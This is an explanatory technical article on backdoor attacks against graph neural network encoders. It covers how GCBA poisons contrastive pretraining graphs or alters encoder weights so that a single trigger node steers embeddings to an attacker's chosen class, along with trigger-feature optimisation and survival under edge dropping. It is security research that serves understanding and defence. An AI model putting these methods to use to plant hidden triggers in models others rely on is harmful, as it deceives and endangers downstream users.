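# Backdoors in Graph Contrastive Pretraining and Graph Prompt Learning

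## Graph encoders, contrastive pretraining, graph prompts and backdoors

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations; in a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called its features, which might record the words in a paper. A graph encoder is a graph neural network that turns a node and its surroundings into a short vector, called the node's embedding. A simple classifier can then predict a label from the embedding, such as a paper's field or an account's credit standing.

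Labelling data takes a lot of work, so researchers often train the encoder on an unlabelled graph first and adapt it to a task later. The people who adapt the encoder may download it, and other parts of the system, from someone else. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants at some point in this process. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the output the attacker chose.

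### Message passing

Graph encoders work by message passing, in which each layer replaces a node's vector with a blend of that vector and its neighbours' vectors. For example, three nodes in a row, A–B–C, might each have a single feature, with values 6, 0 and 3. If each layer takes the average over a node and its neighbours, the values after one layer are 3, 3 and 1.5. After a second layer, C's value is 2.25, the average of 3 and 1.5. No edge connects A and C, but A now affects C through B, so raising A's initial feature from 6 to 12 would raise C's final value to 3.25.

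If a fourth node, with feature 9, is attached to C, then C's value after one layer is 4 instead of 1.5. Someone who can add a neighbour can therefore change a node's embedding without changing the node's own features. With plain averaging, the effect shrinks as the node gains genuine neighbours. If it has forty, the added node is one of 42 terms in the average, which also includes the node itself.

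Many of the experiments in this field use a graph convolutional network, or GCN, which takes a weighted sum instead of a plain average:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{D}^{-1/2}\hat{A}\hat{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row per node at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the raw features. $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix (1 where an edge exists, 0 elsewhere) plus the identity matrix, which makes every node its own neighbor. $\hat{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees in $\hat{A}$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In the example, A contributes to B with weight $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 3}$, about 0.41, before multiplication by $W^{(l)}$. With two layers, a common choice, a node's embedding depends on everything up to two edges away. To embed a whole graph, the model adds a readout step that pools the node embeddings,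 for instance by summing them.

### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining trains the encoder without labels. It randomly alters the graph twice to produce two versions, called views, and trains the encoder so that each node's embeddings can be matched across them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced GRACE, a widely used method of this kind, in *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning*. GRACE creates each view with two types of random change, called augmentations. It drops some edges, and it masks some feature dimensions by setting them to zero for every node. For Cora, a small citation network, they dropped edges with probability 0.2 in one view and 0.4 in the other, and masked feature dimensions with probability 0.3 and 0.4.

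A node's embeddings in the two views form a positive pair, which training should pull together. Its embedding paired with any other node's forms a negative pair, which training should push apart. The InfoNCE loss puts both aims into one expression. In GRACE's version, the loss for node $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\theta(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{e^{\theta(u_i,v_i)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{\theta(u_i,v_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{\theta(u_i,u_k)/\tau}}$$

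where

- $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of node $i$ in the first and second view;
- $k$ runs over all the other nodes, so $v_k$ and $u_k$ supply the negatives from the other view and from the same view;
- $\theta$ measures similarity: the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, after each has passed through a small auxiliary network;
- $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

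Training averages this loss over all nodes and over both orders of the views. For example, if the positive pair has similarity 0.9, the only negative has similarity 0.1, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.18. It rises to about 0.69 if the negative also has similarity 0.9. *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which presented the first backdoor attacks on this kind of training (known together as GCBA), omits the final sum from the loss, so all negatives come from the other view.

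The augmentations determine what the encoder learns to ignore. If an edge appears in only one view, the loss still favours matching embeddings, so the encoder becomes less sensitive to that edge. Too much alteration leaves little to learn from. Zhu and colleagues note that at a drop rate of 0.9, most nodes lose all their neighbours. With moderate alteration, the method works well. A linear classifier on GRACE embeddings reached 83.3% accuracy on Cora, against 82.8% for a GCN trained with labels throughout.

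Three other methods recur in the attack literature. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed GCA as a successor to GRACE in *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation*. It keeps the contrastive loss but no longer treats all edges and features alike. It scores each edge by how central its two end nodes are, then drops low-scoring edges more often, and it does much the same for features. CCA-SSG, described in *From Canonical Correlation Analysis to Self-supervised Graph Neural Networks* (2021), uses no negative pairs. Its objective keeps the information that augmentation leaves unchanged and discards the rest. One part of its loss penalises the distance between the two views' embeddings. Another discourages different embedding dimensions from carrying the same information, which stops the encoder from satisfying the first part by giving every node the same embedding. GraphCL compares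 whole graphs instead of nodes. In the version that Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024) use in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, the positive pair is a graph and a copy with some links added or removed, and the other graphs in the dataset serve as negatives.

### Adapting the encoder to a task

The lightest option is linear probing, in which the user freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings. Zhu and colleagues test their encoders this way in both papers, using logistic regression.

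Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on the user's own data. This can improve the fit, but *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists two drawbacks: the pretraining objective may differ a good deal from the task, and the encoder may forget what it had learned. Forgetting is also a problem for an attacker, because fine-tuning can break the link between a trigger and its intended embedding. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) found that earlier attacks were weaker after fine-tuning.

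Graph prompts are a compromise. The encoder stays frozen and the user trains a small add-on, the prompt, usually together with a small classifier, the task header. A modest number of labelled examples is enough; Lin and colleagues used 100 per class. The main designs differ in what they add and where:

- **All-in-One** adds a learned subgraph. Its prompt nodes have feature vectors of the same length as ordinary nodes, and dot products between vectors determine which prompt nodes link to each other and to the input graph. The combined graph then goes through the frozen encoder, so the prompt takes part in message passing. Lyu and colleagues call the same method ProG and use 15 prompt nodes.
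- **GraphPrompt** adds a learned vector inside the model. It multiplies each node embedding $h_v$, entry by entry, by a prompt vector $p_t$ for task $t$, and only then pools the nodes: $s_t = \text{Readout}(\{p_t \odot h_v\})$. The vector works like a set of volume controls, one per embedding dimension. The header has no trainable weights at all: it computes a centre for each class from the labelled examples and assigns an input to the most similar centre.
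- **GPPT** also learns vectors, but recasts classification as link prediction. One vector, the task token, stands for each possible label. Another, the structure token, represents the neighbourhood of the node in question. The model predicts the label whose task token is most likely to link to the structure token.

With clean data and a GCN encoder on Cora, Lin and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for GPPT, 73.7% for GraphPrompt and 66.2% for All-in-One. For security, where each method adds the prompt probably matters more than these differences in accuracy. An All-in-One prompt is a small graph attached to the input, as are many triggers.

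### What makes an attack a backdoor

In ordinary supervised training, the attacker attaches the trigger to some training nodes and gives those nodes the label of the target class. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) writes the attacker's objective as a sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{v \in V_B} \ell(f(v), y_t) + \sum_{u \in V_C} \ell(f(u), y_u)$$

The first sum runs over the poisoned nodes $V_B$ and is small when the model $f$ assigns them to the target class $y_t$. The second runs over the clean nodes $V_C$ and is small when $f$ assigns them their correct labels $y_u$. The loss $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. If the attacker drops the second sum, the model will misclassify clean nodes and the user will notice.

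Contrastive pretraining has no labels to alter, so attackers aim at a point in embedding space, the target embedding, and rely on the later classifier to give that point the label they want. Zhang and colleagues use a trigger of just one extra node, and they point out that adding a node to a real network may only require publishing a dummy paper or opening an account.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with untargeted poisoning and adversarial examples. Untargeted poisoning also tampers with the pretraining graph, but it aims to make the embeddings worse in general. CLGA, for example, changes edges to raise the contrastive loss, which leaves the victim with a poor encoder but no trigger to activate later. An adversarial example does not tamper with training. The attacker searches for a change to one particular input that makes a finished model err. The boundary between adversarial examples and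 backdoors is less clear than these definitions suggest. If a single attached node pushes most inputs on an unaltered encoder to the same class, researchers who study it call it a natural backdoor, though it could also be called a reusable adversarial example.

### Where the attacker acts

Attack papers make quite different assumptions about the attacker's access, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows them. In every row of the table, the attacker must also be able to attach the trigger to an input at test time.

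| What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows or holds | What the attacker lacks | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The clean graph, and some nodes of the target class | The contrastive method and training settings | Zhang and colleagues |
| Encoder weights, task known | The pretrained encoder, some unlabelled nodes, a few nodes of the target class | The pretraining graph and the user's classifier | Zhang and colleagues |
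| Encoder weights, task unknown | The pretraining data, architecture and training method | The user's data, task and prompt method | Lyu and colleagues |
| Prompt and task header | The frozen encoder, the user's task and data, the prompt method | The pretraining data and method | Lin and colleagues |
| Test input only | The pretrained encoder, some unlabelled nodes, a few nodes of the target class | Any means of altering the encoder | Zhang and colleagues |

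Some of these assumptions are generous to the attacker. The attacker who supplies a prompt knows the user's task and dataset completely. Lin and colleagues justify this by imagining a malicious service provider that prepares prompts for its customers. The attacker who works before the task exists knows far less, so they cannot choose a target class in advance and must accept whichever class the user's classifier later assigns to the target embedding.

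An attack's success in one setting is also poor evidence that it will succeed in another. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) found that existing attacks trained against a supervised GCN on the PubMed citation network did not transfer to other training methods.

### The recurring datasets

Most of the experiments use the same six public graphs. Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and DBLP are citation networks, with papers as nodes and subject areas as classes. In Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers, the nodes are products, the edges join products that customers often buy together, and the classes are product categories.

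| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| DBLP | 17,716 | 105,734 | 1,639 | 4 |
| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 119,081 | 745 | 8 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 245,861 | 767 | 10 |

The figures come from the two papers by Zhu and colleagues. Edge counts vary between publications because some authors count each edge once and others count it in both directions. For example, Zhang and colleagues list 10,556 edges for Cora. Their DBLP count of 105,734 matches the table, so that figure probably already counts both directions. All six graphs have fewer than 20,000 nodes, far fewer than a commercial payment or social network.

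### Measuring success

The main metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly, and the accuracy drop is the difference in clean accuracy between an untouched model and the attacked one. An attacker wants a high ASR and an accuracy drop near zero. Persistence is how much of the ASR remains after the user adapts the model on clean data. For example, if the ASR falls from 90% to 45%, half of it remains.

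ASR has a weakness, since some inputs would land in the target class with no trigger at all. The flipping rate leaves those out and asks how many of the remaining inputs the trigger moves. If a share $b$ of the inputs already goes to the target class, and the trigger does not dislodge them, then

$$\text{flipping rate} = \frac{\text{ASR} - b}{1 - b}$$

An attack's success rate (ASR) can be far higher than its flipping rate. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared their poisoning attack with a crude baseline that uses a randomly chosen existing node as the trigger. On DBLP, with GRACE as the pretraining method, the baseline had an ASR of 88.2% but a flipping rate of 0%. The classifier already assigned 88.2% of the tested nodes to the target class without the trigger, and adding the trigger moved no others into it.

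The same problem affects the real attack on that dataset, though less severely. Its ASR was 95.3% and its flipping rate 73.3%, so by the formula about 82% of its test inputs were already in the target class. The test may also have been very small. The percentages match 81 successes in 85 attempts, with 70 of the 85 nodes already in the target class and the trigger flipping 11 of the other 15. This count is inferred from the published figures, but if it is right, the flipping rate is based on only 15 nodes. On Cora, the attack had an ASR of 96.2% and a flipping rate of 95.9%, so the choice of metric hardly matters there.

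The 2024 studies of graph prompts by Lin and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues use ASR and clean accuracy as their main measures, not the flipping rate. This matters most when there are few classes. On PubMed, which has three classes, a classifier might well assign a third of the test inputs to the target class without a trigger, and an ASR of 70% would then correspond to a flipping rate of 55%.

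## Mapping triggered nodes to a chosen embedding

The attacker has no labels to falsify, so they choose a target embedding instead. They usually take the embedding of a real node from the target class and make the encoder place every triggered node close to it. If the user's classifier later assigns that point to the target class, it will probably assign the triggered nodes there too, even though the user's own data and training are clean. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) describes the same pattern across contrastive learning generally, with attacks changing the geometry of the embedding space rather than the class boundaries.

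### Why a linear classifier inherits the backdoor

How close a triggered node has to land depends on the classifier. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that the user trains a linear classifier, which gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot x + b_c$ for an embedding $x$. The margin of the target class $t$ over a rival class $k$ is

$$m(x) = (w_t - w_k)\cdot x + (b_t - b_k)$$

and the classifier prefers the target class whenever $m(x)$ is positive. If $z$ is the target embedding, moving from $z$ to $x$ cannot change the margin by more than the norm of the weight difference times the distance moved:

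$$m(x) \geq m(z) - \lVert w_t - w_k \rVert \, \lVert x - z \rVert$$

For unit-length vectors, the distance follows from the cosine similarity $s$ and equals $\sqrt{2-2s}$.

Suppose the margin at the target embedding is 1 and the weight difference has norm 3. A triggered node with cosine similarity 0.98 to the target embedding is 0.2 away, so its margin is at least $1 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, and it is classified as the target class regardless of the direction of the error. At a similarity of 0.90, the distance is about 0.45 and the lower bound is about −0.34, so the target class is no longer guaranteed. The node may still land in the target class, because the bound assumes that the error points in the worst possible direction. In this example, the bound guarantees the target class only when the similarity is above about 0.944.

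With more than two classes, the condition has to hold against every other class. Real embeddings may also differ in length, which affects a linear classifier but not cosine similarity. The argument also requires $m(z)$ to be positive. If the classifier mislabels the target embedding, moving triggered nodes closer to it pushes them toward the same wrong class, which doesn't help the attacker.

### The precedent in image encoders

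The idea came to graphs from computer vision. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021; published 2022) backdoored image encoders so that any image containing a small white square would get an embedding similar to that of a reference image. The earlier Latent Backdoor Attack planted a backdoor in a classifier that other people would adapt to their own tasks, but it needed plenty of labelled data from the target task. BadEncoder needs a clean encoder, unlabelled images, and as little as one picture of the target class, which the attacker can find on the internet.

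The attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first moves the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's embedding close to the one the clean encoder produced, and the third does the same for ordinary images. Jia and colleagues removed each loss in turn, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10 and a classifier trained on STL10, both collections of small photographs in ten classes. With a clean encoder, the classifier's accuracy was 76.1%.

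| Loss removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Move triggered images towards the reference | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| Keep the reference image in place | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| Keep ordinary images in place | 50.1% | 9.1% |

The last row is surprising because the attack fails without the loss meant to protect accuracy on clean images. Jia and colleagues explain that the damaged encoder leads to a less accurate classifier, which then misclassifies the reference image.

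They also ran the attack with each of three pictures of trucks as the reference, and the success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The classifier classified only the first picture as a truck. The 0.2% is well below the 10.4% that the trigger achieved on an untouched encoder, so the attack was probably sending images reliably to some other class. Using all three pictures together raised the rate to 99.2%, so an attacker who can collect several examples is less likely to fail because of a bad one.

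BadEncoder remains a standard test case for defences: *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which concerns the detection of backdoored image encoders, includes it among its attacks.

### One trigger node and two losses

Zhang and colleagues brought the method to graphs in 2023 with GCBA-crafting, the version of their attack that modifies an encoder after training. The attacker downloads a clean encoder, modifies it and republishes it. The attacker has a crafting set $V_c$ of unlabelled nodes and a much smaller set $\tilde V_t$ of nodes known to belong to the target class. In a citation network, for example, the attacker could collect papers at random and read them to find a few on computer security.

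The trigger is a single new node $v_\delta$ with features $\delta$, joined by one edge to the node under attack. Writing $f$ for the clean encoder, $f'$ for the altered one and $v \oplus v_\delta$ for a node with the trigger attached, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{bkd}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \in V_c,\; \tilde v \in \tilde V_t}\; \text{sim}\big(f'(v \oplus v_\delta),\, f'(\tilde v)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{clr}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \in V_c \cup \tilde V_t}\; \text{sim}\big(f'(v),\, f(v)\big)$$

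where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the nodes listed and $\text{sim}$ is a measure such as cosine similarity. The attacker minimises $L_{\text{bkd}} + \lambda L_{\text{clr}}$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

Minimising $L_{\text{bkd}}$ moves the embeddings of triggered nodes towards those of known members of the target class. But the altered encoder produces both embeddings in the similarity, so a useless encoder that gave every node the same embedding would also minimise this loss. $L_{\text{clr}}$ rules this out by penalising differences between the altered and clean encoders' embeddings of clean nodes.

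The target nodes are part of that second average, so $L_{\text{clr}}$ combines two objectives that BadEncoder splits into separate losses. But BadEncoder by default gives the reference images as much weight as all the ordinary images together, whereas here, if the attacker had five target nodes and 216 crafting nodes, the target nodes would make up only about 2% of the average. This looks like a weakness because the attack depends on the target nodes staying inside their class, although the success rates below suggest that it rarely mattered in these experiments.

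### Choosing binary features by gradient descent

The attacker also tunes the trigger's features, and only $L_{\text{bkd}}$ depends on them. In a citation network, these features are ones and zeros that record which words a paper contains. Gradient descent changes values in small steps, so it can't directly tune features that must be zero or one. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because there are more than $10^{33}$ ways to choose 14 of Cora's 1,433 features.

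Zhang and colleagues start from the features $\delta_0$ of an existing node and optimise a flip vector $p$, which records which of them to change:

$$\delta = \delta_0 + (1 - 2\delta_0) \odot p, \qquad p = \sigma(\tau\phi)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A feature keeps its value where $p_i = 0$ and switches between 0 and 1 where $p_i = 1$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ can take intermediate values and the attacker can run gradient descent on the unrestricted vector $\phi$. The vector $\phi$ starts at zero, which makes every entry of $p$ equal to 0.5. The temperature $\tau$ (unrelated to the one in the contrastive loss) starts at 1 and rises during training, which drives the entries of $p$ towards 0 or 1. The final trigger keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $p$ and sets the rest to zero.

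For example, suppose a node has three features, $\delta_0 = (1, 0, 0)$, and training has reached $\phi = (0.1, 0.8, -0.5)$. At $\tau = 1$ the flip vector is about $(0.52, 0.69, 0.38)$, with no entry close to 0 or 1. At $\tau = 10$ it is about $(0.73, 1.00, 0.01)$. If $K = 1$, only the second entry is kept, and the trigger becomes $(1, 1, 0)$, which is the original node with one word added. If $K = 2$, the first entry is also kept, at 0.73, which changes the first feature to 0.27, a value no real paper could have. The attacker would then need a higher temperature or a final rounding step.

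The feature budget is $K$ divided by the number of features. GCBA-crafting uses 1% by default, or about 14 words on Cora. The attacker updates the encoder's weights and $\phi$ in each of 600 rounds. A small budget is enough because the encoder can learn to react strongly to the trigger. The variant that leaves the encoder unchanged uses 15% by default.

### Success rates and the cost in accuracy

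For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues pretrained each encoder on part of a graph (1,899 nodes for Cora) and withheld that part from both the attacker and the user. The attacker's crafting set on Cora had 216 nodes, 8% of the graph. They used three citation networks and two social networks, BlogCatalog (5,196 users) and Flickr (7,575 users). The success and flipping rates below are for GRACE encoders. The last column gives the range over GRACE, GCA and CCA-SSG, and a negative number means accuracy rose.

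| Dataset | Crafting nodes | ASR | Flipping rate | Accuracy drop, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 216 | 96.3% | 95.8% | 8.8 to 9.8 |
| CiteSeer | 266 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 5.3 to 6.1 |
| DBLP | 213 | 100% | 100% | −4.3 to 2.5 |
| BlogCatalog | 125 | 86.5% | 83.3% | 0.5 to 4.2 |
| Flickr | 182 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The flipping rates stay close to the success rates, so the success rates reflect the attack rather than a target class that is often predicted anyway. However, each dataset was tested with only one target class, and BadEncoder's truck results are a reason to test more.

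Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy, which seems fair for Flickr but doubtful for Cora. They measured 81.6% accuracy for an ordinary GRACE encoder on Cora, and an 8.8-point loss would reduce that to about 73%. A user who compared the republished encoder with the original or with published benchmarks would almost certainly notice the drop, but a user without either might not. By comparison, BadEncoder usually reduced accuracy on images by less than one point, and the poisoning version of GCBA changed Cora accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

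Altering the encoder, rather than tuning the trigger, seems to reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues used a randomly chosen existing node as the trigger and altered only the encoder, Cora accuracy fell by 10.3 points, slightly more than in the full attack. The success rate was still 79.9%, and a trigger with random flips reached 87.0%. So most of the attack's success on Cora also comes from the altered weights, and discrete optimisation of the trigger adds roughly 9 to 16 points. On Flickr it adds nothing, since all three versions reached 100%.

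Shrinking the crafting set to a tenth of its default size reduced the accuracy drop and kept the success rate above 80%, even though $L_{\text{clr}}$ covers only the nodes in that set and lets other embeddings drift. Zhang and colleagues attributed the smaller drop to fewer examples changing the encoder's weights less. A larger feature budget also reduced the drop, perhaps because a more distinctive trigger is easier for the encoder to separate from clean nodes. An attacker can therefore preserve some accuracy by accepting a lower success rate or a more conspicuous trigger.

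The architecture matters too. With a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, the attack on a GRACE encoder for Cora succeeded every time, with a drop of only 1.7 points. With the other two pretraining methods, the drops were again 8.7 and 10.1 points.

### The attacker must know the class in advance

GCBA-crafting works only if the attacker already knows the target class and has examples of it. This is plausible when the attacker republishes an encoder that everyone uses for the same task. It is much less plausible for a general-purpose encoder, because its users will define classes the attacker doesn't know about.

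Lyu and colleagues tested what happens without that knowledge. They clustered the embeddings of clean pretraining data and used a cluster centre as the target embedding, chosen either at random or for being farthest from the other clusters. In one test on Cora, with a GAT encoder and an All-in-One prompt, the random choice had a success rate of 76% but cut clean accuracy from about 65% to 33%. The farthest centre had a success rate of zero. With GraphPrompt, neither choice got above 14% on the same dataset and architecture. Exceptions included a 90% success rate on CiteSeer, with no loss of accuracy, under a version of All-in-One that adds meta-learning. These tests changed the adaptation method as well as the attacker's knowledge, so they don't show how much of the failure is due to the missing class. Lyu and colleagues also used the adapted attacks as baselines for CrossBA, their own attack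 for encoders whose task is still unknown.

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes between moving triggered nodes to any single class and moving them to a class the attacker chooses. Against SAMGPT, a system that pretrains on several graphs and adapts to new ones with prompts, the random-centre version of the attack sent 61.7% of triggered Cora nodes to a single class, but the rate was 8.8% when the attacker had to choose the class. The second figure is the first divided by seven, the number of classes in Cora, and dividing by each dataset's number of classes also reproduces the figures for the other four datasets. The attacker could therefore still move nodes together but had to guess which class they would end up in.

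If the encoder shares its embedding space with a language model, text can help define the target embedding. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) move the embeddings of triggered nodes towards the centre of the target class's text embeddings, while keeping those of clean nodes close to their own texts. Their attacker also controls the text encoder, but still has to pick the class before the victim trains the model.

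## How augmentations carry a trigger into the encoder

An attacker who republishes an encoder can train it to react to the trigger, but one who can only poison the pretraining graph must leave the training to the victim, who drops edges and masks features at random. In the 2023 experiments on GCBA-poisoning, the trigger mostly survived these augmentations even though it was attached by a single edge.

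### Poisoning without labels

The attacker starts with a clean graph, chooses a target class and attaches trigger nodes to some of the nodes that already belong to that class. By default, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the target class, or a few dozen papers in Cora. All the trigger nodes have the same features. The attacker then publishes the graph and waits for someone to pretrain on it. At test time, the attacker attaches another trigger node to an input from a different class.

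The attacker tunes the trigger's features with the same flip vector as in GCBA-crafting, but to reduce the ordinary contrastive loss of a surrogate encoder trained on the poisoned graph. The feature budget is 30%, or about 430 words on Cora, compared with 14 words for GCBA-crafting. This makes the trigger much more conspicuous, but the attacker can't train the victim's encoder to respond to a faint one.

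The attacker poisons only the target class instead of falsifying labels. SSL-Backdoor, an earlier attack on image encoders, similarly added a trigger only to images of the target class, but it worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that presenting the trigger and the class together does not link them strongly in contrastive training, so they looked for a stronger link in the augmentations.

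### Both views, one view or neither

If training drops each edge with probability $p_1$ in the first view and $p_2$ in the second, the edge between a trigger and its node has three possible fates:

$$P(\text{both}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

$$P(\text{one}) = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

$$P(\text{neither}) = p_1 p_2$$

With drop rates of 0.2 and 0.4, which GRACE uses for Cora, the edge to the trigger appears in both views 48% of the time, in one view 44% of the time and in neither 8% of the time. Training draws new views each round, so over 200 rounds a poisoned node would have its trigger in both views about 96 times, in one view about 88 times and in neither about 16 times.

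The calculation treats the edge as one unit. Some software stores an edge as two one-way entries and drops them independently. In that case, the percentages apply to the entry that carries messages from the trigger to the poisoned node.

### Why one view can be enough

Suppose the trigger edge survives only in the first view. The positive pair then consists of a triggered embedding $u_i$ and a clean embedding $v_i$ of the same target-class node. Let $s$ be their similarity and $q$ the positive pair's share of the denominator in the InfoNCE loss. The loss is $-\log q$, and its slope with respect to $s$ is

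$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s} = -\frac{1-q}{\tau}$$

The slope is always negative, so gradient descent increases the similarity $s$. With a single negative at similarity 0.1 and $\tau = 0.5$, the slope is −1 at $s = 0.1$ and about −0.34 at $s = 0.9$. The pull is therefore stronger when the triggered embedding is farther from the clean one.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the attacker's goal, with the clean view as the target embedding. CCA-SSG also penalises the distance between the two views, so the argument applies to it too.

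The argument has a gap, however, because an encoder could also make the two views match by ignoring the trigger, and edge dropping is meant to make the encoder less sensitive to individual edges. An encoder that ignored the trigger on target-class nodes would probably ignore it on other nodes too, and the attack would fail.

A simplified model from computer vision helps to explain why training need not end there. Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, assume that the embedding of a triggered input $x_*$ is a blend of the embeddings of the clean input $x$ and the trigger $r$:

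$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. They developed the model for images, but message passing also blends a node with its neighbours. If $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ have length 1, the similarity between a triggered view and a clean view is

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x) = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\, f(r)\cdot f(x)$$

Training can raise this by shrinking $\alpha$, which means ignoring the trigger, or by turning $f(r)$ towards $f(x)$. Since every poisoned node belongs to the target class, turning $f(r)$ towards $f(x)$ also turns it towards that class. Adding the trigger to a node from another class would then move that node's embedding towards the target class too. Both options lower the loss, so the algebra alone can't determine which one training will favor.

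The model also suggests that a trigger can become tied to a class even when both views contain the trigger. Multiplying two blended embeddings produces cross terms between the trigger and the target-class node, with a combined weight of $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.2$ the weight is 0.32, compared with 0.2 in the one-view case. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the model omits the rescaling of blended embeddings to length 1.

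### The ablation

Zhang and colleagues tested the three cases by changing how the augmentations treat the trigger edges. They do not name the dataset, but the normal result matches the one for GRACE on Cora.

| Trigger edges during pretraining | ASR | Flipping rate | Accuracy drop, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropped at random, as normal | 96.2% | 95.7% | 0.2 |
| No trigger nodes in the graph | 7.4% | 0% | 0.2 |
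| Never dropped | 100% | 100% | 0.3 |
| Always in exactly one view | 81.2% | 78.0% | 0.2 |

The last row shows that this encoder, at least, had not learned to ignore the trigger. The trigger moved 78% of the nodes that were not already in the target class into it, even though training never compared two triggered views.

The third row is harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind the attack. When the edge is never dropped, the trigger and the target-class node appear together in both views. Zhang and colleagues considered this kind of co-occurrence too weak in images, but here it gave the best result. Edge dropping did not remove the backdoor, and the encoder could learn it from the one-view case alone. However, the attack did not need edge dropping and may have been slightly weaker because of it.

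I would put little weight on the gap between 96.2% and 100%.

In a test of 85 nodes, as the DBLP percentages suggest, it would amount to about three nodes. The fall to 81.2% would be about 13 more nodes and is less likely to be chance. The experiment also uses only one trigger budget, tests no intermediate drop rates, and apparently covers only one dataset and one contrastive method.

### Heavier dropping and feature masking

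A defender might hope to bury the trigger by dropping more edges. The formulas show how far they would have to go:

| Drop rates in the two views | Both views | One view | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Moderate increases in the edge-drop rate mostly leave the trigger in one view instead of both, and the encoder can still learn the backdoor from one view. Even at a rate of 0.7, the trigger appears in at least one view about half the time. At 0.9, it is usually absent from both, but so are most of the genuine edges that the encoder needs.

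Dropping genuine edges also makes a surviving trigger more influential. With plain averaging, a trigger attached to a node with four neighbours is one of six terms, counting the node itself, or 17% of the average. If training drops two of the neighbours and keeps the trigger, the trigger's share rises to 25%.

GCA drops edges between less central nodes more often, and a trigger node with a single edge has very low centrality. GCA should therefore drop trigger edges more often than the average edge, yet the attack succeeded every time against it on Cora and CiteSeer. This is some indirect evidence that the attack can survive a higher drop rate, but it isn't a controlled test, because GCA differs from GRACE in other ways, including how it masks features.

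Feature masking removes part of the trigger but does not hide it. At GRACE's masking rates for Cora, a trigger with 430 changed features would keep about 301 of them in one view and 258 in the other. Masking would often hide a trigger that depended on a single word, but a trigger spread over hundreds of words can lose many of them and still work. Heavier masking would weaken it further, but would also remove the same words from every genuine paper. Zhang and colleagues did not test masking separately, but they did test random subsampling, a defence that removes whole nodes as well as masking features.

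### Results by contrastive method

With the default settings, the attack had the following success rates, with flipping rates in brackets:

| Dataset | GRACE | GCA | CCA-SSG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 96.2% (95.9%) | 100% (100%) | 73.3% (70.9%) |
| CiteSeer | 94.6% (94.3%) | 100% (100%) | 83.3% (81.9%) |
| DBLP | 95.3% (73.3%) | 100% (100%) | 98.8% (80.0%) |
| BlogCatalog | 100% (100%) | 90.6% (89.7%) | 98.8% (98.2%) |
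| Flickr | 97.4% (97.1%) | 93.9% (93.3%) | 85.5% (84.0%) |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points, so this attack is much harder to notice from accuracy than GCBA-crafting. The attacker may not need many poisoned nodes, since the success rate changed little when Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the target class from 1% to 15%.

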